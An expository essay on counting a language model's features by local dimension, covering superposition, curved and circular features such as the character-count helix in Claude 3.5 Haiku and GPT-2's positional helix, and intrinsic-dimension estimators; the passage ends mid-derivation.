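# Multidimensional features and the problem of counting features by local dimension

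## What does it mean to count features by local dimension?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network has learned, describe those lists in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Nobody knows how many features a large language model represents, but the number would be useful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that being able to list every feature would be a significant step towards showing that a model lacks certain kinds of internal machinery, such as machinery for deliberate deception.

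One proposed geometric way to estimate the number of features is to count the independent directions in which the list of numbers varies across inputs very similar to a given one. This count is the local dimension. If every feature takes up exactly one direction, the local dimension should equal the number of features present in that input. Some features take up more than one direction (the days of the week lie on a circle in some language models), which makes the count harder to interpret. Even when each feature has a single direction, getting from the local dimension to the total number of features requires extra information.

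### Features as directions

A layer of width $m$ has $m$ neurons, and each neuron takes one numerical value for a given input. These values are the coordinates of a point, or vector, in an $m$-dimensional activation space. A language model computes one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so "an input" here means a token in its context.

Language models mostly don't give each feature its own neuron. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which may align with one neuron or involve many. The best-known evidence for such directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for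 "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

On this picture an activation vector is a weighted sum. Let $A$ be the active set, meaning the features present in one particular input. Let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength. Then

$$h = \sum_{i \in A} a_i w_i .$$

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies a small artificial model, uses one random variable for whether a feature is present and another for how strongly it is expressed. This separation is useful here because local dimension responds to changes in strength.

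An $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but if any two directions are allowed to overlap by some small fixed amount, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$ (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Superposition means storing more features than the activation space has dimensions, and it works because few features are active at once. In the smallest case, described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. A readout that keeps positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second is right whenever at most one is active, but wrong when both are, since they cancel. If each feature is independently active on 0.2% of inputs, both are active on about four inputs in a million.

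Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

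The width of a layer hardly constrains how many features a real network stores in it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its width, even if a linear readout has to recover them. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) rank the relevant quantities from smallest to largest as the numbers of active features, neurons, features and possible active sets, with each far larger than the one before.

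### Local and global dimension

The local dimension at a point is the number of independent directions in which activations vary near that point. The global dimension is the number of directions needed to span all the activations.

To see what the first of these picks up, hold the active set fixed and let the strengths vary freely. A small change in $a_i$ moves $h$ a little way along $w_i$. By combining such changes one can reach every nearby point in the subspace that the active directions span, and no point outside it. If the active directions are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others, the subspace has exactly as many dimensions as there are active features. (In the language of calculus, the derivative of $h$ with respect to $a_i$ is $w_i$, and the local dimension is the rank of the matrix with these vectors as columns.)

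The global dimension is the number of dimensions spanned by the directions of all features, active or not. If there are fewer features than neurons and the directions are independent, it equals the number of features. Once it reaches $m$, adding features cannot increase it, because vectors in an $m$-dimensional space span at most $m$ dimensions.

In the pentagon, an input with one active feature has local dimension 1 and an input with two has local dimension 2. The global dimension is also 2. Neither measurement equals the number of features, which is 5.

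### A layer with 10,000 features

Suppose a layer of width 1,000 represents 10,000 features, each present on 0.2% of inputs. This much crowding is reasonable by the field's standards. The post *how much superposition is there* describes a synthetic benchmark with 16,000 features in 768 dimensions.

The average number of active features per input is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, so the local dimension averages 20. If features occur independently, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and most inputs will have between 11 and 29 active features. The global dimension is at most 1,000, while the true number of features is 10,000.

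Dividing the average of 20 by the frequency, 0.002, gives the total of 10,000 features, but this requires knowing the frequency separately. If each feature were present on 2% of inputs, the same average would mean 1,000 features, which would fit in the layer without superposition. At 0.02%, it would mean 100,000. The global dimension could be 1,000 in all three cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

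In principle, the spread of local dimensions could reveal the frequency of features. If features are independent and have equal frequency $p$, the variance of the number active is the mean times $(1 - p)$. With a mean of 20, the variance is 19.96 at a frequency of 0.2% and 19.996 at 0.02%. No realistic measurement could separate these two values, and any tendency of features to occur together would shift the variance by much more than the difference between them.

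The count is even harder to estimate when features occur at different frequencies. The average local dimension is then the sum of all the individual frequencies, whether or not features occur independently. To get the count, we have to divide that sum by the mean frequency of all features, including the rarest. If we add 90,000 features to the example that each appear once in a million inputs, the count rises from 10,000 to 100,000, but the average local dimension rises only from 20 to 20.09. Features this rare are plausible. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who are only modestly well known, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in well under one token in a million.

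This first route is somewhat circular, because a researcher would normally have to identify features to measure how often they occur, and anyone who had identified them all could count them directly. This is not a problem in a toy model, where the direction of every feature can be read from the weights. *Emergent phases of superposition* can therefore compute an effective number of represented features from the lengths of the feature vectors, and features that the network has dropped hardly contribute. In a trained language model, the features are not known in advance, and Elhage and colleagues left open the question of how to estimate their frequencies.

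### From local subspaces to a total

A second approach is to compare the subspaces that the active directions span at each of many points. This uses more of the local measurement than a count of dimensions does, because each subspace also has a position in activation space.

Collecting directions from each subspace without merging duplicates overcounts features. *Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling* (2007) shows that finding a set of directions from which every signal needs only a few is closely tied to finding a small collection of low-dimensional subspaces that together contain all the signals. But its construction takes a separate set of directions from each subspace, so it can count the same feature again for every subspace that contains it. For 7,500 points with 20 active features each, this could give as many as 150,000 directions for a layer with 10,000 features.

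The remedy is to intersect the subspaces. If two inputs share exactly one active feature, their subspaces should intersect in a single line, which is the direction of that feature. Novikov and White (2022) built a full algorithm on this idea in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*. They estimate the subspace that each sample's active directions span, then intersect these subspaces to obtain single directions, and discard duplicates.

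The numbers in the example suit this method well. Two active sets of 20, drawn at random from 10,000 features, share 20² / 10,000 = 0.04 features on average. About one pair in 25 overlaps, and about 98% of those share exactly one feature. With 7,500 points, each feature would appear about 15 times, and the chance that any feature appeared fewer than twice would be around 5%. The researcher would compare 28 million pairs, find each feature's line about a hundred times, remove the repeats and be left with 10,000 lines. The method doesn't require knowing the features' frequencies in advance, and the researcher can work them out afterwards by counting how many of the subspaces contain each line.

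Intersecting two subspaces at a time is not enough when more features are active. If each input activates 200 of 10,000 features, two inputs share four features on average, and their subspaces intersect in something larger than a line. In that case Novikov and White intersect more subspaces at once, since three such inputs share only 0.08 features on average.

Rare features are still a problem, though a more ordinary one, because the second route can only count features that appear in its sample. A feature present once in a million inputs has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 7,500 points, and one would need about two million points to expect it twice. Intersections also can't separate features that always occur together, because every subspace that contains one also contains the other. Novikov and White avoid this by assuming that every possible active set of a given size is equally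 likely. That assumption doesn't hold for text, where a feature for French and a feature for French articles will tend to be active on the same inputs.

In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied, features that occur together are often orthogonal, which makes a narrow subset of the data easy to describe. But they doubted that such local bases would together describe the model over its full range of inputs. The intersection method is an attempt to get from local descriptions to a global one, and it works in theory under strong assumptions.

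### What both routes assume

Four assumptions connect local dimension to the number of active features, and a total built on local dimension by either route inherits them.

- Each feature has one direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues adopt this in their model while noting recent evidence of features with more complicated geometry. A feature that varies in two directions can add two to the local dimension.
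- Strengths vary, and vary independently. A feature that is always expressed at the same strength adds nothing, because no nearby activation differs from $h$ along its direction. Two features whose strengths rise and fall in lockstep add one dimension between them.
- The active directions are linearly independent. Twenty directions chosen at random in a space of 1,000 dimensions will be. In tighter quarters they may not. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place red, green and blue at equal angles in a plane, and when all three are present the local dimension is still 2. A dark red and a medium salmon then land on the very same point. For the intersection method, the combined active directions of the inputs under comparison must also be independent.
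- Neighbours share an active set. If a nearby point has a different set of features, its variation mixes two subspaces and the count comes out wrong.

The second assumption is easy to overlook because much of the theory doesn't make it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues let each feature be either 0 or 1, and Novikov and White carry out their proofs with strengths of plus or minus one. In such a model the possible activations are isolated points, so the local dimension is zero everywhere, however many features are active. Novikov and White can still recover the subspaces because their algorithm doesn't use small neighbourhoods. To find the subspace of one sample, they give extra weight to all other samples that correlate with it, near or far, and take the directions in which the weighted collection varies most. Their algorithm supports the second half of the second route, where the subspaces are intersected,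 but it doesn't show that local dimension can supply the first half.

The fourth assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy with real data. Ten thousand features can form about $4 \times 10^{61}$ different active sets of size 20, so inputs drawn at random would practically never share one. A researcher has to construct similar inputs or hope that natural text repeats itself enough. Weak features are also a problem because, if a feature can be active at an arbitrarily small strength, every neighbourhood of an input where it is absent contains inputs where it is barely present. Novikov and White rule this out by requiring every active feature to exceed some minimum strength. All of this also assumes that the local dimension is known. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte, 2026) finds that common estimators of a closely related quantity do not track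 its true value in neural networks.

### Counting the units of a sparse autoencoder

Most attempts to list the features of a language model use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a smaller network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A penalty keeps most of its units, called latents, at zero on any one input. Each latent has one direction, so if training matched latents to features one to one, the number of latents in use would equal the number of features. Bricken and colleagues even call the learned directions "features".

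The problem is that the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already listed choosing how many features to look for as one of the difficulties of this approach. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the number of latents matches the number of features either. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

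## How much dimension does a circular or curved feature add?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A single angle gives a day's position on the circle, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. Neuroscientists call these two quantities intrinsic dimension and embedding dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, define a structure's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of continuous variables that fix a position on it, and its embedding dimension as the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2. Warping the ring can raise its embedding dimension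 to 3 or more, but its intrinsic dimension stays 1.

Local dimension follows the intrinsic dimension. From close enough, any smooth curve looks like a short straight segment, however much it bends further along.

A network's layers can raise a curve's embedding dimension by bending it into new directions, but most can't raise its intrinsic dimension, so it doesn't become a surface. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) illustrates how ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can raise the embedding dimension. For instance, the points (−1, 2), (1, 1) and (3, 0) lie on a line, but ReLU moves the first to (0, 2), and the three points then need a plane. Schulte proves that intrinsic dimension never increases from one layer to the next, provided each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, as most do.

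### The sum rule

The formula $h = \sum a_i w_i$ gives every feature one direction. To allow for circles and curves, we can replace each term with a point on a feature manifold:

$$h = \sum_{i \in A} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of feature $i$, and the function $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this model an additive mixture of manifolds. Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension $d_i$ and lies in a flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line from the origin), the formula reduces to the old one. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a model they can reason about exactly and don't claim that it holds for real networks.

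The argument for single directions also applies to multidimensional features. With the active set fixed, a small change in any of the $d_i$ coordinates of feature $i$ moves $h$ in a direction tangent to the manifold. If the coordinates vary independently and these tangents are linearly independent, the local dimension is the sum of the $d_i$ over the active features.

Magnitude needs separate treatment. Write a feature's term as $a_i \gamma_i(\theta_i)$, where $\gamma_i$ traces out a curve and $a_i$ scales it up or down. A change in $\theta_i$ moves $h$ along the curve, and a change in $a_i$ moves it directly away from the origin of the feature's subspace or towards it. On a circle around the origin these two motions are perpendicular, so a magnitude that varies separately adds a dimension. On a ray they are the same motion, so it doesn't. The rule is therefore

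$$\text{local dimension} = \sum_{i \in A} (d_i + s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the magnitude supplies a further direction of variation and 0 if it doesn't.

| Feature | What varies while it is active | Adds to local dimension | Directions it occupies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off feature of fixed strength | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ray | strength | 1 | 1 |
| Circle of fixed radius | angle | 1 | 2 |
| Circle of varying radius | angle and radius | 2 | 2 |

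A ray and a circle of fixed radius add the same amount to local dimension, so we can't distinguish them by local dimension alone, but they occupy different numbers of the layer's dimensions. In the model of Bhalla and colleagues, superposition begins when the $k_i$, which correspond to the last column of the table, add up to more than the layer's width.

Some features have more than one coordinate even without counting magnitude. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, Bhalla and colleagues found that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate. Such a surface adds 2 dimensions, or 3 if its magnitude also varies independently.

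Papers differ on whether a feature's dimension includes its magnitude. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) holds that all features have a magnitude but doesn't count it as a dimension. Its "one-dimensional feature manifold" is a curve together with all its scaled copies, which form a two-dimensional surface. Bhalla and colleagues do count magnitude, so a ray has dimension 1. To apply the sum rule to a published result, a reader has to check which convention the paper uses.

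The condition that tangents be independent is fairly mild if each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace, as Engels and colleagues propose. In their version of the superposition hypothesis, any unit vector from one feature's subspace has a dot product of at most some small $\delta$ with any unit vector from another's. They don't fix $\delta$, but if the dimensions of the active features' subspaces add up to 22, any value below 1/21 guarantees that all 22 directions are independent. The rule can fail when features share a subspace. For example, three circles of fixed radius in the same plane can't add more than 2 dimensions in total.

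### Circles in the layer of 10,000 features

Suppose 1,000 of the layer's 10,000 features are circles of varying radius and the rest are rays, with each feature present on 0.2% of inputs. The average input then activates 18 rays and 2 circles, so the mean local dimension is 18 + 2 × 2 = 22. A researcher who assumes one direction per feature divides 22 by 0.002 and gets 11,000 features instead of 10,000.

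The division gives the sum of the dimensions that all the features contribute when active, which is 9,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 2 = 11,000. If the circles had a fixed radius, the mean would be 20 and the count would be correct. The count would also be correct if the circles had varying radius and 1,000 of the other features were on/off features of fixed strength, because the extra 1,000 dimensions from the circles would offset the 1,000 missing from the on/off features. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the features are rays.

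An error of 10% is small compared with the errors that come from not knowing the frequencies, but it grows if the multidimensional features are active often. Suppose all 10,000 original features are rays, and we add one circle of varying radius that is active on every input. The mean number of active features is now 21 and the mean local dimension is 22. Dividing 22 by the mean frequency of the 10,001 features, about 0.21%, gives roughly 10,480, so one extra feature has raised the count by about 480. Some features are always active, such as a token's position in the text.

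### Tangents that turn

The other route to a total collects local subspaces from many points and looks for what they share. Circles cause a different problem here.

A circle of fixed radius $r$ in a plane has points $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$. Its tangent at angle $\theta$ has direction $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, which turns with $\theta$. A ray gives the same line wherever we measure it, but the circle's line changes from one patch to the next, so the number of distinct lines depends on the patch width the researcher chooses. Patches 10° wide divide the circle into 36 and yield 18 distinct lines, since tangents on opposite sides are parallel. Patches 5° wide yield 36 lines.

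Intersecting the subspaces doesn't help, because two inputs that express the feature at different angles have different tangent lines, which meet only at the origin. The researcher would conclude that the inputs share nothing. Two inputs at nearly the same angle share a line, which the researcher would list as a new feature. With 1,000 circles of fixed radius and patches 10° wide, the list would grow to 27,000 lines (9,000 from rays and 18,000 from circles), whereas dividing the mean local dimension by the frequency would have given exactly 10,000.

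If the radius varies, the results are reversed. The local subspace of a flat circle then contains both the tangent and the outward direction, which together span the circle's plane, so every patch gives the same plane. The researcher finds 9,000 lines and 1,000 planes, a correct total of 10,000, while the division gives 11,000.

A varying magnitude doesn't rescue the method when the curve twists through more than two dimensions. An example is the closed curve

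$$\gamma(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta),$$

which goes once around a circle in its first two coordinates while it goes twice around another in its last two. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 and its embedding dimension is 4. With varying magnitude, the local subspace at $\theta$ is the plane spanned by $\gamma(\theta)$ and its tangent $\gamma'(\theta)$.

On a flat circle, the tangent turns towards the centre, and that direction already lies in the plane. On this curve the tangent turns partly out of the plane, so the plane tilts as one moves along. We can test whether two of these planes share a line by taking the determinant of the four vectors that span them. For points an angle $\theta$ apart it equals

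$$2(1-\cos\theta)^2(2+\cos\theta),$$

which is zero only when the two points coincide. Any two different points therefore have planes that meet only at the origin, and 36 patches give 36 planes. With real data, planes from neighbouring patches would look nearly alike, and the count would depend on how much difference the researcher tolerates before calling two planes distinct.

### Character position in Claude 3.5 Haiku

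Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a twisting curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They looked at how the model breaks lines in text of fixed width. Emails, source code and court judgments often have a maximum line length, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. To do that, it has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains, because its input consists of tokens of varying length with no character counts attached.

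The researchers removed all the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width, and by the third line it placed breaks correctly with high probability. The researchers then recorded the number of characters since the last break for each token.

A linear regression on the activations after an early layer predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that some direction tracks the count, but the representation may extend in other directions as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The top six directions captured 95% of the variance among the means. The means trace something like a helix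 in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three.

The researchers had first noticed the character count through a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of these latents respond to the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and later latents cover wider ranges. Two are active at once for most counts. When they rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. The possible feature counts in this case differ widely, because the model represents one quantity, which takes 150 values, using six directions that ten latents cover.

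Two experiments tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. In the first, the researchers removed the leading principal directions from the activations at one early layer and, for comparison, a random subspace of the same size. Removing the character-count directions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace found this way may also contain parts of other features because of superposition. They think this is less likely here because the character count is active so much of the time.

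The second, more precise experiment used a prompt with an implied limit of 50 characters, whose last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for the true count and added the mean for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the swap to the six-dimensional subspace. This is good evidence that the model reads the count from these directions.

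It is weaker evidence about the exact shape of the activations, because the 95% refers to 150 averages, and averaging removes whatever else varies from one token to the next. The researchers also trained classifiers to read the count from single activations. These had a typical error of 5 characters, so individual activations scatter around the curve. The averages could also hide another coordinate, such as line width. In one range of counts, the researchers found a latent that responds at all line widths and others that respond more strongly on long lines or near the limit, which suggests that the representation of a given count may shift somewhat with the width.

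If the feature is the curve it appears to be, it adds 1 to the local dimension under the sum rule, plus 1 for its magnitude if that varies separately. It probably does, since Gurnee and colleagues interpret the distance from the origin of the subspace as the model's confidence in its estimate. The division method would give a count of two features, while collecting distinct local planes from patches ten characters wide might give 15.

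The same task shows why the sum rule requires the coordinates to vary independently. The model also represents the line width and the number of characters remaining, which is the width minus the count. Any two of these three quantities determine the third. If one activation carried all three as curves of fixed magnitude in separate subspaces, the local dimension would be 2, not 3. By contrast, the characters remaining and the length of the next word can vary independently. Gurnee and colleagues found that, late in the model, these two lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The dimensions of those two curves would add as the sum rule predicts.

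### Why the curve ripples

Each trained classifier responds most strongly to its own count and less to counts on either side, but its response rises again slightly at counts further away. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and explain it with a simplified construction.

With 150 dimensions, each of 150 points around a circle can easily have a unit vector that resembles its neighbours' vectors but is perpendicular to those of points further away. If the vectors are compressed into five dimensions, the compression that best preserves the pattern of similarities keeps the slowest waves around the circle: a constant, a wave with one cycle (which takes two dimensions, a sine and a cosine) and a wave with two cycles (another two). Without the constant, this is the four-dimensional curve from the earlier example, except that the relative sizes of the waves differ.

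If the original similarity had a very narrow peak, the five parts have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two vectors at angle $\theta$ apart is

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

It starts at 1, reaches zero at 72°, falls to −0.25 at about 104°, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. This final rise is the ringing. The same curve appears to ripple in a three-dimensional picture.

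A physical simulation gave similar results. It confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in its similarity pattern. In three dimensions, they settled into a shape like the seam of a baseball.

This explains what happens when many values have to fit into few dimensions, but not why the model uses six dimensions for the count when the regression does so well with one. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons.

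The first is resolution. A model that has to decide whether a word fits should be able to tell 42 characters from 41. On a flat circle of radius 1, 150 evenly spaced points are 0.042 apart. A closed curve in six dimensions that combines waves of one, two and three cycles in equal parts also stays at distance 1 from the origin, but neighbouring points on it are 0.09 apart. A ray holding 150 points at that spacing would have to extend 13.5 from the origin, and its last point would be 150 times as far out as its first. Such large differences in length are awkward in a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, because it rescales each activation before most of its computations.

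The other reason is that a curve allows rotation. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count with the line width. Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, do this by applying learned linear maps to the two vectors and taking a dot product. If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would just multiply them, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the two match. With curves, the head can rotate one to line up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align each count with a slightly larger line width, so they respond most strongly when the limit is near. Several such heads work at different offsets; one alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

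A linear map can slide some twisting curves along themselves, but not all. In the example, turning the first two coordinates by some angle and the last two by twice that angle moves every point the same distance along the curve. Linear maps generally can't do this to the curves from the physical simulation, so the packing argument alone doesn't explain what the heads do. Haiku's curve seems closer to the wave construction. Waves like these capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice. The waves fit less well partly because the latents' ranges widen as the count rises, and regular waves don't widen in this way.

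The number of directions also seems to depend on the range of values represented. For characters remaining, Gurnee and colleagues looked only at values below 40, and two directions capture 92% of the variance in the output of these heads. They attribute the smaller subspace to the smaller range. The character count and the characters remaining are each a single quantity with intrinsic dimension 1, but counting features by embedding dimension would give six for the first and two for the second.

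### Token positions in GPT-2

An earlier example comes from GPT-2, which learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its input and adds it to the vector for the token at that position. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied PCA to the 768-dimensional position vectors of the smallest GPT-2. Three directions explained about 90% of the variance, and in those directions the vectors formed a helix. He notes that a human engineer would probably store the position along a single line. Of nine versions of GPT-2, some of which a group at Stanford had trained separately, he found a clear helix in eight and only a faint one in the largest.

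This is the simplest test of the sum rule, because the position determines the whole vector. Gibson (2025) shows that the lengths of the vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Even the larger variation before that doesn't add to the local dimension, because the length depends only on the position. If we treat the positions as points on a smooth curve, the helix adds exactly 1 to the local dimension where the vectors enter the network.

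Deeper layers have no table of position vectors to read, so Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations over many texts to isolate the effect of position. In GPT-2 and three other model families, they found a smooth, often spiral curve across most layers. They estimated that it occupies about 11 dimensions in GPT-2 and about 9 in Llama 2. The gap between Yedidia's 3 and their 11 is partly due to different layers and criteria. Yedidia asked how much variance three directions explain, while Song and Zhong used a statistical method to count every direction that stands out from noise. An embedding dimension measured on real data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion used.

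Song and Zhong also found that position directions are nearly perpendicular to the directions that carry the text's topic. In GPT-2, the average overlap was about 0.05, compared with 0.1 for random directions. Position and topic should therefore contribute separately to the local dimension, at least on average. Their method also uses averages, and it puts any interaction between position and topic in a leftover term.

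A feature's curve isn't always smooth. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer only on addition problems, the similarities between its position vectors were full of breaks. Low-frequency waves accounted for about half of the pattern, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2. A jagged sequence of points has no well-defined tangent, so the sum rule wouldn't apply to it.

### The same distinction in neuroscience

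Jazayeri and Ostojic describe the same problem in recordings of mouse neurons that track which way the animal's head is pointing. The neurons' joint activity lies on a ring with intrinsic dimension 1, and position on the ring gives the head's direction. But the ring is twisted, so its embedding dimension is much larger than 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population of neurons encodes and embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it. The representation of character count fits this description well, because its extra directions help distinguish and compare counts and don't encode a second quantity.

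De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how large the gap between the two dimensions can get. They considered populations in which each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred value and less to values further away (its tuning curve), and the neurons together cover the whole range. For a circular variable and bell-shaped tuning curves of width $\sigma$, measured as a fraction of the full circle, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance is about $0.44/\sigma$. This is about 2 components for $\sigma = 0.2$, 6 for $\sigma = 0.075$, and 44 for $\sigma = 0.01$. Recording from more neurons raises the measured number only up to this limit. The intrinsic dimension is 1 in every case.

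Haiku's latents resemble these neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. A width of 0.075 on a scale of 150 characters is about 11 characters, which is roughly consistent with latents that respond over ranges of about 20 characters, and the predicted six dimensions match the observed six. The match is weak evidence, because Haiku's ranges widen with the count and the count doesn't wrap around. But it does suggest that encoding one number with many overlapping detectors normally produces a curve with a fairly high embedding dimension.

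De and Chaudhuri show that, for these codes, the number of principal components grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Eight variables with broad tuning would need more than 600,000 components. When each neuron's response is a product of separate responses to each variable, the dimensions multiply, so two variables that need 6 directions each would need about 36 together. They would need only 12 if a network stored them as separate features in separate subspaces. The local dimension would be 2 in both cases, provided the magnitudes are fixed.

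De and Chaudhuri's results assume that a code can use any number of dimensions, but a language model must fit many features into one layer. Haiku's curve fits into six dimensions, and the ringing comes from that compression. De and Chaudhuri's results are still a reason not to infer the number of features from a PCA. Intrinsic dimension is the better guide to how many variables a population encodes. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) treat it as the minimum number of encoded variables. They also report that neuroscientists have used many different and possibly unreliable estimators, which may be why some studies find high-dimensional manifolds and others low-dimensional ones.

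## Can local dimension be measured reliably on such data?

The sum rule applies to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a point, but a researcher has only a finite sample of activations. Any estimate of local dimension therefore depends on how far away a point's neighbours are and whether they have the same active features as the point, which they usually don't in a language model.

### Two estimators

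Local PCA estimates the dimension near a point by applying PCA to the point's $k$ nearest neighbours. The estimate is the number of principal directions whose variance exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5% of the largest variance. PCA subtracts the neighbours' mean, which leaves them spanning at most $k-1$ directions, so a point with 20 active rays needs at least 21 neighbours, and in practice many more.

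Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN, which needs no such threshold. For each point it uses only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points are spread evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second one. The chance that it lies within a fraction $1/\mu$ of that radius is $\mu^{-d}$, so

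$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}.$$

The density of the points has dropped out, which is the method's main attraction. The formula also implies that the logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$. With $N$ points and ratios $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Facco and colleagues use a slightly different version. They plot $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln\mu$, where $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios at or below $\mu$, and take the slope of the best-fit line through the origin. They leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can distort the fit.

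On 2,500 points, TwoNN gave 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) places it among the best of the estimators that treat data as locally flat. But the median ratio it relies on, $2^{1/d}$, changes little between high dimensions. It is 2 for a line and 1.41 for a plane, but 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.032 for 22. The 10,000-feature layer had a mean local dimension of 20 without circles and 22 with 1,000 of them. If the assumptions hold, 10,000 points are enough to separate 20 from 22, but a slight distortion of the distances would hide the difference. Schulte also shows that TwoNN and its relatives underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows rapidly with the true dimension.

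### One circle, one dimension or two

Take a circle of radius $r$ and a neighbourhood that covers an arc of half-angle $\theta$ on it. Let $\varphi$ be the angle from the middle of the arc, spread evenly between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. A point's coordinate along the arc is $r\sin\varphi$ and its coordinate across the arc is $r\cos\varphi$. The two variances are

$$V_{\text{along}} = r^2\left(\frac12 - \frac{\sin 2\theta}{4\theta}\right), \qquad V_{\text{across}} = r^2\left(\frac12 + \frac{\sin 2\theta}{4\theta} - \frac{\sin^2\theta}{\theta^2}\right).$$

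When $\theta$ is small, $\sin\varphi \approx \varphi$, so the variance along the arc is about $r^2\theta^2/3$. Across the arc, $\cos\varphi \approx 1 - \varphi^2/2$, so the variance is a quarter of the variance of $\varphi^2$:

$$V_{\text{across}} \approx \frac{r^2}{4}\left(\frac{\theta^4}{5} - \frac{\theta^4}{9}\right) = \frac{r^2\theta^4}{45}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{V_{\text{across}}}{V_{\text{along}}} \approx \frac{\theta^2}{15}.$$

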